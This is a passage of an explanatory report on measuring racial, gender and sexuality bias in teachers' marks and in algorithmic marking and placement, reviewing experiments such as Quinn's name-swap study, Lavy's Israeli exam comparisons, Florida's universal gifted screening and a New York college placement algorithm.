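# Can teachers and AI correct each other's bias? Evidence on race, gender and sexuality

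## What it means for a teacher and an algorithm to correct each other

Teachers use their judgement to mark essays, recommend children for advanced classes, write up misbehaviour and report welfare concerns. Sometimes they treat students differently by race, gender or sexuality even when the students' work or conduct is the same. Reformers have long proposed fixed procedures as a remedy, first examinations and more recently computer programs. These programs can also treat groups unequally, and the usual proposed remedy is to have a teacher check their output.

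In this report, an algorithm is any fixed procedure that turns data about a student into a score, a placement or a piece of text. A rule that sends everyone above 80 in maths to the advanced class is an algorithm. So is a language model, an AI system that was trained on large amounts of text and produces marks, comments or plans in response to written instructions.

### One essay, two workflows

Suppose a fourteen-year-old called Amira hands in an essay on whether her town should close its main street to cars. Her school marks essays out of 20.

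In a teacher-first workflow, a student's teacher, Mr Hale, reads her essay and gives it 12. A language model then scores the typed text, without her name, against the same criteria and gives it 15. The school's software flags marks that differ by more than two, and a colleague who has seen neither mark reads the essay. This is algorithmic correction, the use of an algorithm to reduce a disparity that human judgement has caused. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, is open to something similar. Ofqual (2026) called AI promising for quality assurance and for training markers, but said that using AI alone to award marks breaks its rules.

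In an algorithm-first workflow, the model marks the essay before anyone has read it. It produces a 12 and a paragraph of comments, and Mr Hale sees both on his screen next to the essay and Amira's name. He can accept the mark or type in a different one. An override is a reviewer's decision to replace the algorithm's output, as Mr Hale does if he changes the mark. This workflow is human oversight, meaning that a person reviews an algorithm's output and may change it before it takes effect. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* describes a trial of AI marking in UK universities and colleges that made human oversight a condition of taking part.

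When Mr Hale marks first, the model's 15 is an independent second opinion, since the model had neither his mark nor her name. When the model marks first, he has read the number 12 before forming a view, and he may settle near it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a strong temptation for someone with 120 essays to mark on a Sunday evening. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) treats badly designed oversight work as one way oversight can fail, and notes that people usually do this work alongside other duties.

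How closely a person checks the algorithm also varies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual three levels of oversight. A human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop watches and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews performance in aggregate. In a school, Mr Hale would be in the loop if he approved every mark and on the loop if he read only the flagged essays. A head of department who compared average marks by group at the end of term would be over the loop. A steady one-mark penalty against some group would be nearly invisible to Mr Hale in either role, because no single essay would reveal it, but the head of department might see it in the averages.

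### Disparity and bias

A disparity is a difference in average outcome between groups of students, whatever its cause. If girls at the school average 14 and boys 12.5, that is a disparity. Bias is narrower. It means treating students whose work or conduct is the same differently because of their group or a proxy for it. A proxy is a feature, such as a name, a dialect or a postcode, that reveals group membership or substitutes for it.

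The girls may have written better essays, in which case the disparity is not bias. Equal averages can also hide bias, if one group wrote better essays but was marked down to the same average as the other. Lee and Newton (2021) note in *Systematic divergence between teacher and test-based assessment*, a literature review for Ofqual, that attainment gaps alone do not indicate bias in the assessment, because they may reflect real differences in attainment produced by unequal opportunities.

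The meaning of "the same" is open to dispute. Diversity in Education's *Teachers' Perceptions and Expectations and The Black-White Test Score Gap*, a summary in an online research archive, lists three benchmarks for racial neutrality. A teacher can be neutral by treating all groups alike on average, by treating students with the same observable record alike, or by treating students with the same unobserved potential alike. A teacher who perfectly predicts next year's results from this year's marks meets the second benchmark, but fails the third if one group's marks are low because its previous school taught it badly.

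### Three ways to measure bias

The most direct method is to change only the name on identical work. Suppose a researcher sends Amira's essay to 200 teachers, half of whom see "Amira Hassan" at the top and half "Emily Clarke". If the averages come out at 12.8 and 13.5, the gap of 0.7 is bias, chance aside, since nothing else differed. An audit does the same for an algorithm: it compares outputs across groups over many cases, often by changing only the student's stated identity. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, write the quantity for gender as

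bias = average of (score of the male-presenting version − score of the female-presenting version),

where the two versions can differ in pronouns, titles and memberships as well as names.

The method isolates the effect of a cue, which is a great strength, but only the cue that the researcher swaps. If a marker penalises a dialect, both copies of the essay lose the same marks because both contain it. A program that deletes every name before scoring will always pass a name-swap audit, even if the remaining text reveals the student's gender. Teachers may also mark a stranger's essay for a researcher differently from the work of a child they have taught for months. *Systematic gaps in teacher judgement* (Cassagneau-Francis, Macmillan and colleagues, 2025) lists limited populations and doubts about whether the results apply elsewhere among the concerns about such direct tests.

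Comparing anonymous with named marks gets closer to ordinary school life. Suppose class teachers mark the end-of-year essays with names showing, and outside markers mark the same scripts by candidate number. Girls lead boys by 2 marks when names are showing and by 1.2 when they are hidden. The extra 0.8 suggests that knowing who wrote the essay helped girls or hurt boys, but the comparison can't show which. It also misses bias that works through handwriting or dialect, since the anonymous markers saw those too.

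More often the anonymous mark comes from a separate test, and inferring teacher bias from the gap between the two marks then requires assumptions. According to Cassagneau-Francis and colleagues, both assessments must translate ability into marks in the same way, draw out the same performance and have the same measurement error for each group. A class mark that includes speaking will favour whichever group speaks better, even if neither the teacher nor the test is biased. The test itself may also be biased. Zhu (2024), in *New Findings on Racial Bias in Teachers’ Evaluations of Student Achievement*, notes that if a test understates what Black students know, an unbiased teacher will appear to favour them.

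A subtler problem is that measurement error in test scores can look like teacher bias. *Teacher bias or measurement error?* (van Huizen, Jacobs and Oosterveen, 2024) examines this problem for richer and poorer students. Suppose richer students average 70 on a test and poorer students 50, and 80 per cent of the variation in scores within each group reflects real ability and the rest luck. Among students who scored 60, the richer ones were, on average, unlucky and the poorer ones lucky. Their expected true level is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × their group's average, which is 62 for the richer students and 58 for the poorer. A teacher who has watched them all year and judges each one correctly will therefore rate the richer students four points higher, on average, than poorer students with the same test score. An analyst who treats the test score as an exact measure of ability will mistake that difference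 for bias.

The remaining method looks at students who later perform equally and asks how the school had treated them earlier. Among students who went on to pass the same maths exam, what share of each group had teachers placed in the advanced class? This suits placement decisions, where there is no script to mark twice, and it can expose talent that teachers overlooked. But it can find bias where there was none. Suppose a school admits everyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of passing, and placement has no effect on those chances. Each group has 100 students:

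| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of passing | 50 students at 90%, 50 at 60% | 50 students at 60%, 50 at 40% |
| Admitted to the advanced class | 100 | 50 |
| Later pass the exam | 75 | 50 |
| Share of later passers who had been admitted | 100% | 60% |
| Pass rate among those admitted | 75% | 60% |

The school applied the same rule to everybody, yet 40 per cent of the Group B students who went on to pass had not been admitted to the class. The outcome test, an older technique from economics, compares success rates among those admitted. Here it suggests bias against Group A instead, because Group A's admitted students pass more often, as if the school had held them to a higher standard. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose inferring discrimination only when a group is both admitted less often and more successful once admitted.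 They prove that this inference is sound if the likelihood of belonging to a given group only rises or only falls as the chance of success increases, which tends to hold when accurate decisions are about equally hard to make for both groups. Neither group in the table meets both conditions, so the combined test does not falsely indicate discrimination.

Real placements add a further difficulty, because a student's class affects what they learn. A student whom a teacher wrongly placed in a lower set may do worse as a result, and then won't be counted among the students who "later perform equally".

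These methods are hard to apply to sexuality. Most schools don't record it, so researchers can rarely make comparisons that need group averages. In experiments with invented student files, researchers have to state the student's sexuality outright.

### Inconsistency, and what greater accuracy leaves alone

Two teachers can give the same essay an 11 and a 16 without either favouring any group. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this unwanted variability noise, and in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, he set out how it relates to bias in the sense of average error:

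mean squared error = bias² + noise².

A school can measure noise without knowing the correct grade by giving one essay to many teachers and checking how much their grades vary. To measure group bias, it needs one of the comparisons above.

The equation also shows how a tool can make marking much more accurate without making it fairer. Suppose teachers mark girls correctly on average and boys one mark too low, and individual marks vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 3. The mean squared error is 9 for girls and 1 + 9 = 10 for boys. If a new tool cuts the standard deviation to 1 but leaves the averages unchanged, the errors fall to 1 and 2, but boys still lose one mark on average, and more consistently than before. The software that flagged Amira's essay would not help much either, since it reacts only to differences of more than two marks. Averaging the teacher's mark with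 the tool's would leave a bias equal to the average of their two biases, which here is still one mark.

Researchers also use "bias" in other senses. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) uses it for a model's tendency to give lower marks than human raters overall. A marker who takes two marks off everybody is biased in that sense but doesn't change the gap between groups.

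A marker can be consistent and still judge the wrong thing. In Eedi's *AI in Education #1*, Daisy Christodoulou, who works on assessment at No More Marking, gives the example of a 1968 essay-marking program that was consistent and agreed well with human marks, but essentially rewarded length.

### How an algorithm learns the markers' bias

Developers often build a marking program by collecting thousands of essays that teachers have scored and adjusting the program until its predictions come close to those scores. The program then predicts what teachers would have given. If those teachers gave boys lower scores for equal work, the program fits the data better when it also marks boys down.

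Removing gender from the data is the obvious defence, and proxies get around it. Isley and colleagues derive how much bias passes through when the markers' unfairness depends only on the student's group:

model's bias = bias it would have had with fair marks + (unfair advantage in the marks) × (how far changing the gender cues shifts the gender that the model's inputs imply).

Suppose past markers added half a mark for girls and took half a mark from boys, giving girls a one-mark advantage. If changing the cues in an essay raises the implied probability that a girl wrote it from 0.1 to 0.9, a program trained on their marks inherits 0.8 of a mark of that advantage. It inherits none of it if the inputs carry no trace of gender.

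The first term need not be zero. Suppose girls revise their drafts more often, revision improves essays, and the inputs miss its effects. A program that learned from perfectly fair marks may then use signs of gender as a substitute for the missing information. Isley and colleagues recommend restricting the inputs to criteria that experts consider relevant. They concede that biased marks can still distort the weight each criterion receives, so a program may undervalue a legitimate strength because the group that markers disfavoured tends to have it.

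A general-purpose language model may never have seen the school's marks, but it has absorbed patterns from its training text. It might, for instance, prefer the phrasing of native speakers, a possibility that *Can LLMs Grade Short-Answer Reading Comprehension Questions* (2023) raises. That paper defines bias as a departure from human raters' marks that depends on the student's group. The definition is practical, but a model that copied the raters' own prejudice exactly would score as unbiased. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) examines proxies by having a model guess students' backgrounds from their essays and relating its success to bias in its scores.

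### The two hopes

The hope that fixed procedures will make judgments fairer is older than computers. Christodoulou, in *Why is teacher assessment biased?*, recalls the nineteenth-century civil service reformers Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan, who fought to replace family connections with test scores, and the Labour thinkers who later saw exams as a way to protect underprivileged children. An article in Tes, a magazine for teachers, argues that exams are fair because of the impersonality people dislike in them. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, makes the modern legal case for algorithms in government agencies. He argues that they eliminate noise, which prevents unequal treatment to that extent, and that they take no mental shortcuts. He accepts that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination through its inputs or through what it has to predict, but still sees great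 promise in a properly constructed one. On this view, people can inspect a rule and repair it once for everybody instead of having to find prejudice in each teacher separately.

Teachers may be able to correct an algorithm because they know things its data leave out. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on college advising, observes that even where an algorithm outperforms people, they may hold private information that could improve on its recommendation. Holstein and Aleven (2021), in *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*, describe a case from their trials of smart glasses that alert teachers when a student seems to need attention. The glasses showed that a seventh-grader might be off task. The teacher knew this was out of character, asked how the student was feeling, and learned of a break-up the weekend before. The student got permission to take the day off from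 maths. A rule that treats every idle screen alike would have treated this student wrongly, so on this view fairness requires someone who can recognise such exceptions.

But teachers have more of this knowledge about some students than others. Mr Hale can make allowances for Amira if he knows that her father is in hospital. He will learn of such problems sooner from students who confide in him and from parents who write to the school. If those students come mostly from one group, his well-meant overrides will create a gap between groups that was not in the algorithm's marks.

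## Racial and gender bias in teachers' marks, and the effect of fixed criteria

The clearest evidence that some teachers mark by race comes from an online experiment with 1,549 American schoolteachers. David Quinn, an education researcher then at the University of Southern California, ran the experiment and described it in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* (2021). Each teacher read a short handwritten piece that a boy in second grade had supposedly written about his weekend. The boy's brother was called Dashawn in one version and Connor in the other. The versions were otherwise identical, and each teacher saw one at random. Quinn used names that strongly suggest a Black or a white family instead of stating the boy's race, which might have made teachers suspicious.

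The teachers first rated the piece on a seven-point scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", with no explanation of what grade level meant. On a later screen they rated it again with a rubric, a set of criteria describing the work expected at each of four levels. The rubric covered only how well the writer recounts an event.

| Share of teachers who rated the piece | "Dashawn" | "Connor" | Gap |
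|---|---|---|---|
| At grade level or above (general scale) | 30.6% | 35.3% | 4.7 points |
| "Recounts an event with some detail" or better (rubric) | 36.4% | 37.0% | 0.6 points |

The gap on the general scale is statistically significant and the gap on the rubric is not.

A likely reason for the difference is that the general scale left teachers more to guess. Botelho, Madeira and Rangel (2014), in *Discrimination Goes to School*, set out a model of how guessing turns into bias. A teacher who cannot measure ability exactly combines the student's work with an expectation about the student's group:

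estimated ability = (1 − θ) × level the work suggests + θ × level the teacher expects of the group.

Here θ is the variance of the noise in the evidence, divided by the variance of the noise plus the variance of real ability. Suppose two students' work points to 7 out of 10, and the teacher expects 6 from one student's group and 5 from the other's. If θ is 0.3, the teacher estimates 6.7 and 6.4, and this bias can arise even if the teacher dislikes neither group. If clearer evidence cuts θ to 0.05, the estimates are 6.95 and 6.90, and the gap falls from 0.3 to 0.05.

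Quinn's rubric plausibly lowered θ. A teacher can check on the page whether a boy has recounted an event with some detail, but to judge whether his writing is at "grade level", the teacher has to imagine how other seven-year-olds write and compare his work with theirs.

The experiment can't separate this explanation from others, because the rubric also had fewer levels and always came second. It ignored spelling and grammar too, so if teachers were harsher about Dashawn's brother's spelling, the rubric would have removed that penalty by leaving spelling out. And with roughly 775 teachers reading each version, the margin of error on either gap is nearly five points, so a real gap of three or four points could have remained under the rubric.

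Quinn also compared groups of teachers, but treats these results as exploratory. On the general scale, the gap was about 8 points among white teachers and 7 among women, while teachers of colour and men showed no significant gap. On the rubric, the gap among women was 3 points and not significant. The sample was not nationally representative, and smaller groups have wider margins of error, so the results don't establish that men mark more fairly than women.

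### Named and anonymous marks by gender

The teachers in Quinn's experiment had never met the boy. Lavy (2008), in *Do gender stereotypes reduce girls' or boys' human capital outcomes?*, studied teachers marking their own students, using Israel's school-leaving exams. Students sit two papers in each subject, a school paper and then, one to three weeks later, a state paper. Both have the same format and draw on the same bank of questions. The student's own teacher marks the school paper, while two outside examiners mark the state paper without seeing the student's name. Lavy measured bias against boys by how much larger girls' lead over boys was on the school paper than on the state paper.

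In records from 2000 to 2002, Lavy found a bias against boys in all nine subjects he examined, including maths, physics, history and literature. It ranged from 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations, and on average it doubled girls' lead. Israel's final mark is the average of the marks on the two papers, so about half of the bias remained in the marks on students' certificates.

The gap might have arisen because boys revised harder after seeing their school exam results. Lavy checked this with a second-chance English exam taken four months after the school exam, and the gap was almost the same.

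Since 1996, the education ministry had compared school results with state results, and it could withdraw a school's right to award marks if large gaps kept recurring. This comparison can identify a school that marks everyone generously, but marks continued to favour girls slightly while it was in place.

Later comparisons have mostly found the same bias. Terrier (2020), in *Boys Lag Behind*, compared the marks of teachers in 35 French middle schools with those of outside markers who did not know the students' gender. By this comparison, maths teachers favoured sixth-grade girls by 6 per cent. IPP's *A helping hand for girls*, a policy brief on students in the Créteil school district, reports favouritism towards girls in maths but no bias in French. Biased marking also seems to affect learning. Terrier estimates that it accounts for 21 per cent of the ground that boys lost to girls in maths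 during middle school.

Some teachers favour boys. In *On The Origins of Gender Human Capital Gaps*, Lavy and Sand studied how such favouritism early in Israeli schooling affected pupils later. They found that it raised boys' achievement and lowered girls', and made boys more likely and girls less likely to take advanced maths in high school.

Competitive exams for adults in France show that the direction of gender bias can change with the subject. *Teaching accreditation exams reveal grading biases favor women in male-dominated disciplines* compares oral exams with anonymous written ones for about 100,000 candidates in 11 fields between 2006 and 2013. Men gained 3 to 5 percentile ranks from the oral in literature and foreign languages, and the more men dominated a field, the more the oral favoured women. *Stereotypes, Discrimination and the Gender Gap in Science* describes a similar pattern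 in entrance exams for research careers, with women favoured in maths and philosophy and men in literature and biology. Oral exams test different skills from written ones, but a general difference in speaking ability is unlikely to explain these results, because neither sex gained in every subject.

### Race and ethnicity in real marks

Botelho and his co-authors compared the maths grades that teachers gave about 350,000 eighth-graders in São Paulo state, Brazil, in 2010 with the students' scores on an anonymous state test of the same curriculum. Teachers gave white students an average of 6.1 out of 10 and Black students 5.5. Most of this gap was associated with differences in test scores, age and family background. After the researchers also accounted for conduct and the previous year's grades, Black students' grades were still 0.06 of a point lower than white students'.

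This penalty is small. In a simulation, Botelho and colleagues produced gaps of about the same size by rounding Black students' marks down and white students' marks up whenever a mark fell close to a half. Even small penalties matter near the pass mark, and Black students were 0.77 percentage points more likely to fall below it. The gap was significant only among students the teacher had not taught in an earlier year, as the model predicts if teachers have better evidence about students they already know.

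According to Zhu, correcting for random error in test scores halved the Brazilian gap. Zhu made the same kind of correction when examining North Carolina teachers' ratings of students in grades 3 to 8 from 2007 to 2013. Before the correction, teachers appeared to underrate Black students. Afterwards, they were 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points more likely to rate a Black student proficient in maths than a white classmate with the same tested achievement. This may be because the test is biased against Black students, or because teachers raise their ratings to give what seems the more acceptable answer. By contrast, *First Impressions Matter*, a study of fourth- and fifth-grade teachers in the same state, found Black students about 2.5 percentage points less likely to be rated proficient than white classmates with equal scores, according to a summary by the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy.

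German teachers seem to favour minority students. In *Discrimination in Grading?*, Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme (2026) compared teachers' grades with anonymous test scores in German and maths, for more than 80,000 students in each subject. They counted students as minority if they or a parent were born abroad. Minority students did worse than the majority on both measures, but the gap was smaller in teachers' grades, by 0.26 standard deviations in German and 0.20 in maths. About half of this difference arose because minority students were more often in classes or schools that graded leniently. The rest may come from teachers making allowances for disadvantage, since it was larger among teachers who said they demanded much less of weaker students. But the grades also counted oral participation, which the tests did not measure.

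Bredtmann and colleagues note that experiments on marking usually find bias against minority students, while comparisons of real grades with test scores give mixed results. These findings are compatible, because a teacher may expect less of a student with an unfamiliar name and also make allowances for a student whose difficulties they know.

### Marks that reward behaviour

Term grades can include effort, and many teachers say that theirs do. If girls disrupt lessons less and hand in more homework, teachers will grade them above their anonymous test scores even if gender itself does not influence the marking. This objection to treating the gap as evidence of bias is strongest for report grades like those in Brazil and Germany. It is weaker for Lavy's school papers, which should reflect only what the student wrote, and it does not apply to Quinn's experiment.

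To test whether conduct explains the racial gap in marks, Botelho and colleagues compared students who were similar in attendance, physical education grades, parents' reports of their child's effort and students' own accounts of putting off homework. The gap remained after these comparisons. In a 2014 brief on French students, Terrier likewise found that girls' less disruptive behaviour did not seem to explain their advantage.

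Lavy had no direct records of conduct, so he accounted for students' earlier school marks, which should reflect past behaviour. The gap still varied with the teacher's gender, age, experience and family size. He argues that it would not if boys' behaviour were the cause. This is suggestive but not decisive, because boys may behave differently for different teachers.

Ferman and Fontes (2020), in *Discriminating Behavior*, directly tested whether students' behaviour influences teachers' marks, using 2018 records from a company that runs more than a hundred private schools in Brazil. Students sat two kinds of test on the same content, one marked by machine and the other by their teacher. Teachers also logged conduct, such as participation, excessive talking and phone use. Although they gave a separate grade for behaviour, teachers still raised the test marks of well-behaved students and lowered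 those of badly behaved ones. Ferman and Fontes attribute between 20 and 30 per cent of the link between behaviour and teachers' maths marks to this bias.

The bias came largely from written answers, for which teachers can give partial credit. This supports using fixed criteria, because teachers have less room to reward a pleasant student when the points for each step are set in advance.

Ferman and Fontes also found bias by ethnicity and gender, and neither had much connection with recorded behaviour. Behaviour therefore does influence marks, but it doesn't explain away the group gaps in these schools. Adjusting for conduct can also hide bias. A physical education grade, for example, is a teacher's judgement, and if it is biased, adjusting for it hides some of the bias researchers are trying to measure. Botelho and colleagues accept that their estimate may be too low for this reason.

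### Telling teachers about their own stereotypes

Some schools try to reduce teachers' bias directly instead of changing the marking procedure. *Revealing Stereotypes* (Alesina, Carlana and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach in northern Italy, where teachers gave immigrant students marks about 0.1 points lower, on a scale from 3 to 10, than native students with the same test scores.

The teachers first took an Implicit Association Test, which infers stereotypes from reaction times. They sorted names such as Fatima and Francesca and adjectives such as "smart" and "lazy" to the left or right of a screen. The test treats slower sorting when immigrant names share a side with positive words as a sign of a negative stereotype. About two thirds of the teachers scored in the range that the test's designers call moderate to severe.

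The experiment covered 533 teachers in 65 schools. In half of the schools, chosen at random, the researchers offered teachers their results by email just before the January grades, and in the rest they made the offer shortly afterwards. The early offer narrowed the grade gap between native and immigrant students by 0.35 points. Immigrants' grades rose by about 0.2 points and natives' fell by about 0.15. The chance that a teacher failed an immigrant student dropped by about 6 percentage points.

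The change of 0.35 is much larger than the original penalty of 0.1, but the first figure comes from January and the second from June, and Italian teachers fail far more students in January. When the researchers converted their result to the June pattern, it was still about 0.23. They think stereotypes probably lowered immigrants' marks more in January, but no standardised test takes place then, so they could not check whether teachers were now marking immigrants fairly or too generously. They acknowledge that teachers who had been marking fairly may also have reacted, and so favoured immigrants.

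A smaller online experiment with 179 teachers gives some support to that worry. Everyone received a general message about bias, and about half also received their own test result. Three weeks later they marked ten short answers with randomly assigned names. Among teachers who received only the general message, those with a stereotype score of zero marked answers with immigrant names an estimated 0.42 points higher than comparable answers with native names. On average the personal result did not change the gap, but it led teachers with strong stereotypes to mark answers with immigrant names more generously. Because everyone received the general message, the experiment can't show the effect of that message alone.

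It is also unclear how well the test identifies biased markers. In the Italian schools, each teacher took one version with male names and one with female names, and the two scores correlated at only 0.28. Quinn gave the teachers in his study a similar test and, among the 675 with valid scores, found no relation between stereotypes and the gap in their ratings. The email may have worked partly by reminding teachers, just before grading, that someone had noticed the problem.

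### What an algorithm has to beat

A trial that compares a marking program with teachers' ordinary marks will overstate how much the program itself adds to fairness. The software at Amira's school, for example, scores anonymous typed text against set criteria, but the school could have anonymity and a rubric without buying anything. Suppose teachers who see names mark one group 0.7 lower for the same essays, and the program cuts this gap to 0.1. The vendor would claim an improvement of 0.6. If teachers who mark anonymous scripts with a rubric also cut the gap to 0.1, the program has added nothing to fairness, though it may be faster or cheaper. The trial therefore needs this second group of teachers, as does any trial of a language model that follows a rubric.

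Anonymous marking and rubrics are cheap, but they have limits, and an algorithm could be useful where they fail. Mr Hale can't mark Amira's essay anonymously if he watched her write it, and he may recognise her handwriting. Quinn cautions that a rubric may be less effective against opinions a teacher has already formed about a particular child. His teachers also had a simple task and no time limit, so rubrics may help less in ordinary marking. Earlier research suggests that rubrics make marking more reliable only if teachers learn how to use them. In these cases, the realistic alternative to an algorithm is to have a colleague mark a typed copy without a name, but the colleague's time costs money.

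Anonymous marking removes favouritism as well as penalties. In Israel it would narrow the gap between girls and boys. In Germany, if part of the difference is favouritism, it would widen the gap between majority and minority students, and so would a program that reproduced anonymous marks perfectly. Botelho and colleagues instead recommend giving teachers more information, by sending them each student's result on the state test, which São Paulo kept from them, and by keeping them with the same students for longer. They tested neither policy, but there was no gap among students whom teachers already knew, which is a reason to try the second.

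## Placing students by test or prediction instead of referral

Unlike a mark, which judges work a student has already done, a placement decides what work the student will do next. Many American schools test a child for an advanced programme only after a teacher or parent refers the child. If nobody refers a talented child, there is usually no record of the mistake.

### Testing every child in a Florida district

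*Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students* (Card and Giuliano, 2016) used the records of one large Florida district to find out which students referral had been missing. State law required an IQ of at least 130 for gifted education. The minimum was 116 for disadvantaged children, defined as those who were still learning English or whose family income qualified them for free or reduced-price school lunches. Teachers and parents referred children, mostly in first and second grade, and a district psychologist then tested their IQ. Parents who did not want to wait could pay for a private test.

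Even with the lower bar, 28 per cent of gifted third-graders in the early 2000s were Black or Hispanic, compared with 60 per cent of all students. Thirteen elementary schools had no gifted third-graders in 2004 or 2005, while the gifted rate was nearly 10 per cent at the thirteen schools with the fewest children on subsidised lunches.

In spring 2005 the district began giving every second-grader a non-verbal reasoning test, which took less than an hour of class time. Children who scored at least 130, or 115 if they were disadvantaged, could go on to the full IQ test. NBER's *Who Gets into Gifted and Talented Education Programs?* (2015), a summary of the research, says this screening replaced referral, but teachers and parents could still nominate children and still had a say in the final decision. The IQ thresholds also stayed the same. The district used the test to supplement adults' nominations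 by finding children they had overlooked.

| Share of third-graders classed as gifted | 2004–05 | 2006–07 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| Black | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Hispanic | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Disadvantaged | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Not disadvantaged | 5.1% | 6.6% |

How much the racial disparity shrank depends on the measure. White children were about five times as likely as Black children to be classed as gifted before screening, and just under three times as likely afterwards. But the gap in percentage points barely changed, from 4.7 to 4.9. The gap between white and Hispanic children halved, from 3.7 points to 1.9. After allowing for existing trends, Card and Giuliano estimate that screening raised the gifted rate by 2.7 points for Hispanic children, 0.9 for Black children and 0.7 for white children, though the increase for white children is not statistically significant. Gifted rates at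 similar schools elsewhere in Florida hardly moved in these years, so a statewide change is unlikely to explain the increases.

Card and Giuliano compared the children who qualified before and after the change to describe those whom only screening had found. About 80 per cent of these children were disadvantaged. About 46 per cent were Hispanic and 23 per cent Black, compared with 16 and 12 per cent of the children who would have qualified through referral anyway. In the screening group, 29 per cent had parents whose main language was English, compared with 74 per cent in the referral group. Card and Giuliano also count girls among the overlooked, but the difference between girls' share of the screening group (56 per cent) and of the referral group (45 per cent) is within the margin of error.

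Many of the disadvantaged children whom screening found scored well above the cutoff. Their average IQ was about 124, the same as that of disadvantaged children who came through referral, and a fifth scored 130 or more. But their results on the state's reading and maths tests were lower, which suggests that adults were referring children who did well at school and missing able children whose schoolwork stood out less. A teacher who refers on schoolwork alone treats children with the same school record alike, but may treat children with the same IQ differently. Whether this counts as bias depends on whether schoolwork or IQ ought to matter. The data also don't show whether it was teachers or parents who failed to refer a child. Parents who speak little English, for example, may never have heard of the programme.

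The district cut its funding for IQ tests in 2007 and suspended screening in 2010. By 2011 the share of third-graders identified as gifted had fallen back to its 2004–05 level, although it had risen at the comparison schools. The shortage of IQ tests may explain part of the fall. Still, teachers and parents had apparently not learned to refer similar children after several years of seeing which ones qualified.

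Evidence from elsewhere confirms that teachers miss many able children, though not always along lines of race or income. *Improving Identification Practices in Gifted Education*, from the American research centre NCRGE, reports that almost 30 per cent of students in the top tenth for ability fall outside the top 30 per cent on teachers' ratings. But among students of equal ability, race, family income and learning English do not consistently predict the rating. In one large district, *The (Conference) Room Where it Happens* (2025) found that Black, Hispanic and low-income students were 1.3 to 5.4 times as likely to enter gifted education as other students with similar test scores and teacher ratings. Lower thresholds like Florida's could explain this, as could allowances by the staff who make the final decision.

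*Detection of High Abilities* reports that testing every student found a much larger share of able students, including girls, than official statistics show when students are identified by nomination. This evidence is weaker than Florida's because it compares one sample of students with figures for different students.

### Predicting who will pass a college course

American community colleges admit nearly everyone who applies, and many use a placement test to sort new students into college-level or remedial courses. Students pay tuition for remedial courses but earn no credit towards a degree. *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez, 2024) compared the most widely used test with a predictive algorithm at seven public colleges in New York state. The experiment covered 12,526 students who entered between 2016 and 2018.

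The researchers began with each college's records of past students who had taken a placement test and gone straight into a college-level course. College staff agreed to define success as a grade of C or better in that course. For each college and subject, the researchers then fitted an equation of this form:

chance of success = a + b × high-school average + c × placement-test score + other terms.

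The other terms included the number of years since high school and the type of diploma. Fitting the equation means finding the weights a, b, c and so on that make its predictions best match past results. The researchers kept the equations simple because the colleges' placement software could handle little else.

Suppose a college calculates a student's predicted chance as −0.9 + 0.016 × high-school average + 0.004 × test score. A student with a high-school average of 85 and a test score of 40 has a predicted chance of 0.62, and a student with an average of 70 and a score of 80 has one of 0.54. If the college requires a predicted chance of 0.6, only the first student enters the college-level course, whereas requiring a test score of 60 instead would admit only the second.

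To help colleges choose a cut-off, the researchers gave them spreadsheets with the likely consequences of each one. Their sample spreadsheet has these figures for English:

| Lowest acceptable chance of success | Share placed in the college-level course | Share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Existing test rule | 40% | 60% |
| 45% | 75% | 60% |
| 55% | 60% | 65% |
| 65% | 20% | 70% |

The pass rate is higher than the cut-off because the cut-off is the weakest admitted student's chance of passing, and most of the others have better chances. Faculty chose cut-offs that would keep pass rates at their past levels. In the sample spreadsheet, that cut-off is 45 per cent, which nearly doubles the number of students in college-level English.

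A computer then assigned each new student at random to the existing test rule or the algorithm. Neither students nor instructors knew which system had made a placement. The researchers could work out what both systems would have recommended for every student, so they could also study the cases where the two disagreed.

### Changes in placements and gaps

The algorithm changed the English placement of 55 per cent of the students assigned to it and the maths placement of 23 per cent (28 per cent of those who sat the maths test). Most of those students moved to a higher course. In English, 49 per cent of students moved up and 6 per cent moved down, and in maths 15 per cent moved up and 8 per cent moved down.

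Students in the algorithm group attempted 1.1 fewer remedial credits than the test group, which averaged 3.5. They earned 0.56 more college credits than the test group's average of 16.8, though this gain is marginally significant. Among students who took both placement tests, the gain was clearer, at 1.3 credits. The algorithm group passed 63 per cent of the college credits they attempted, close to the test group's 64 per cent.

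Where the algorithm and the test disagreed, the algorithm's placements were better. Students whom only the algorithm would have placed in college-level maths passed 50 per cent of the maths credits they attempted, while those whom only the test would have placed there passed 40 per cent. In English, the figures were 53 and 41 per cent.

The effect on gaps between groups was mixed:

| | College-level maths: share under the test | Change with the algorithm | College-level English: share under the test | Change with the algorithm |
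|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40.0% | +10.7 points | 54.0% | +29.7 points |
| Black | 28.7% | +5.4 points | 37.4% | +38.5 points |
| Hispanic | 41.8% | +3.6 points | 50.5% | +30.9 points |
| Women | 33.6% | +14.0 points | 49.1% | +33.5 points |
| Men | 42.6% | +1.3 points | 49.3% | +31.8 points |

In English, the gap between white and Black students fell from about 17 points to about 8. In maths, Hispanic students went from slightly ahead of white students to about 5 points behind, even though more of them reached the college-level course than before. The maths gap between white and Black students also seems to have widened. Bergman and colleagues tested 16 such differences. After a strict correction for the number of tests, Black students' larger gain in English, women's larger gain in maths and Hispanic students' smaller gain in maths remained significant, but Black students' smaller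 gain in maths did not.

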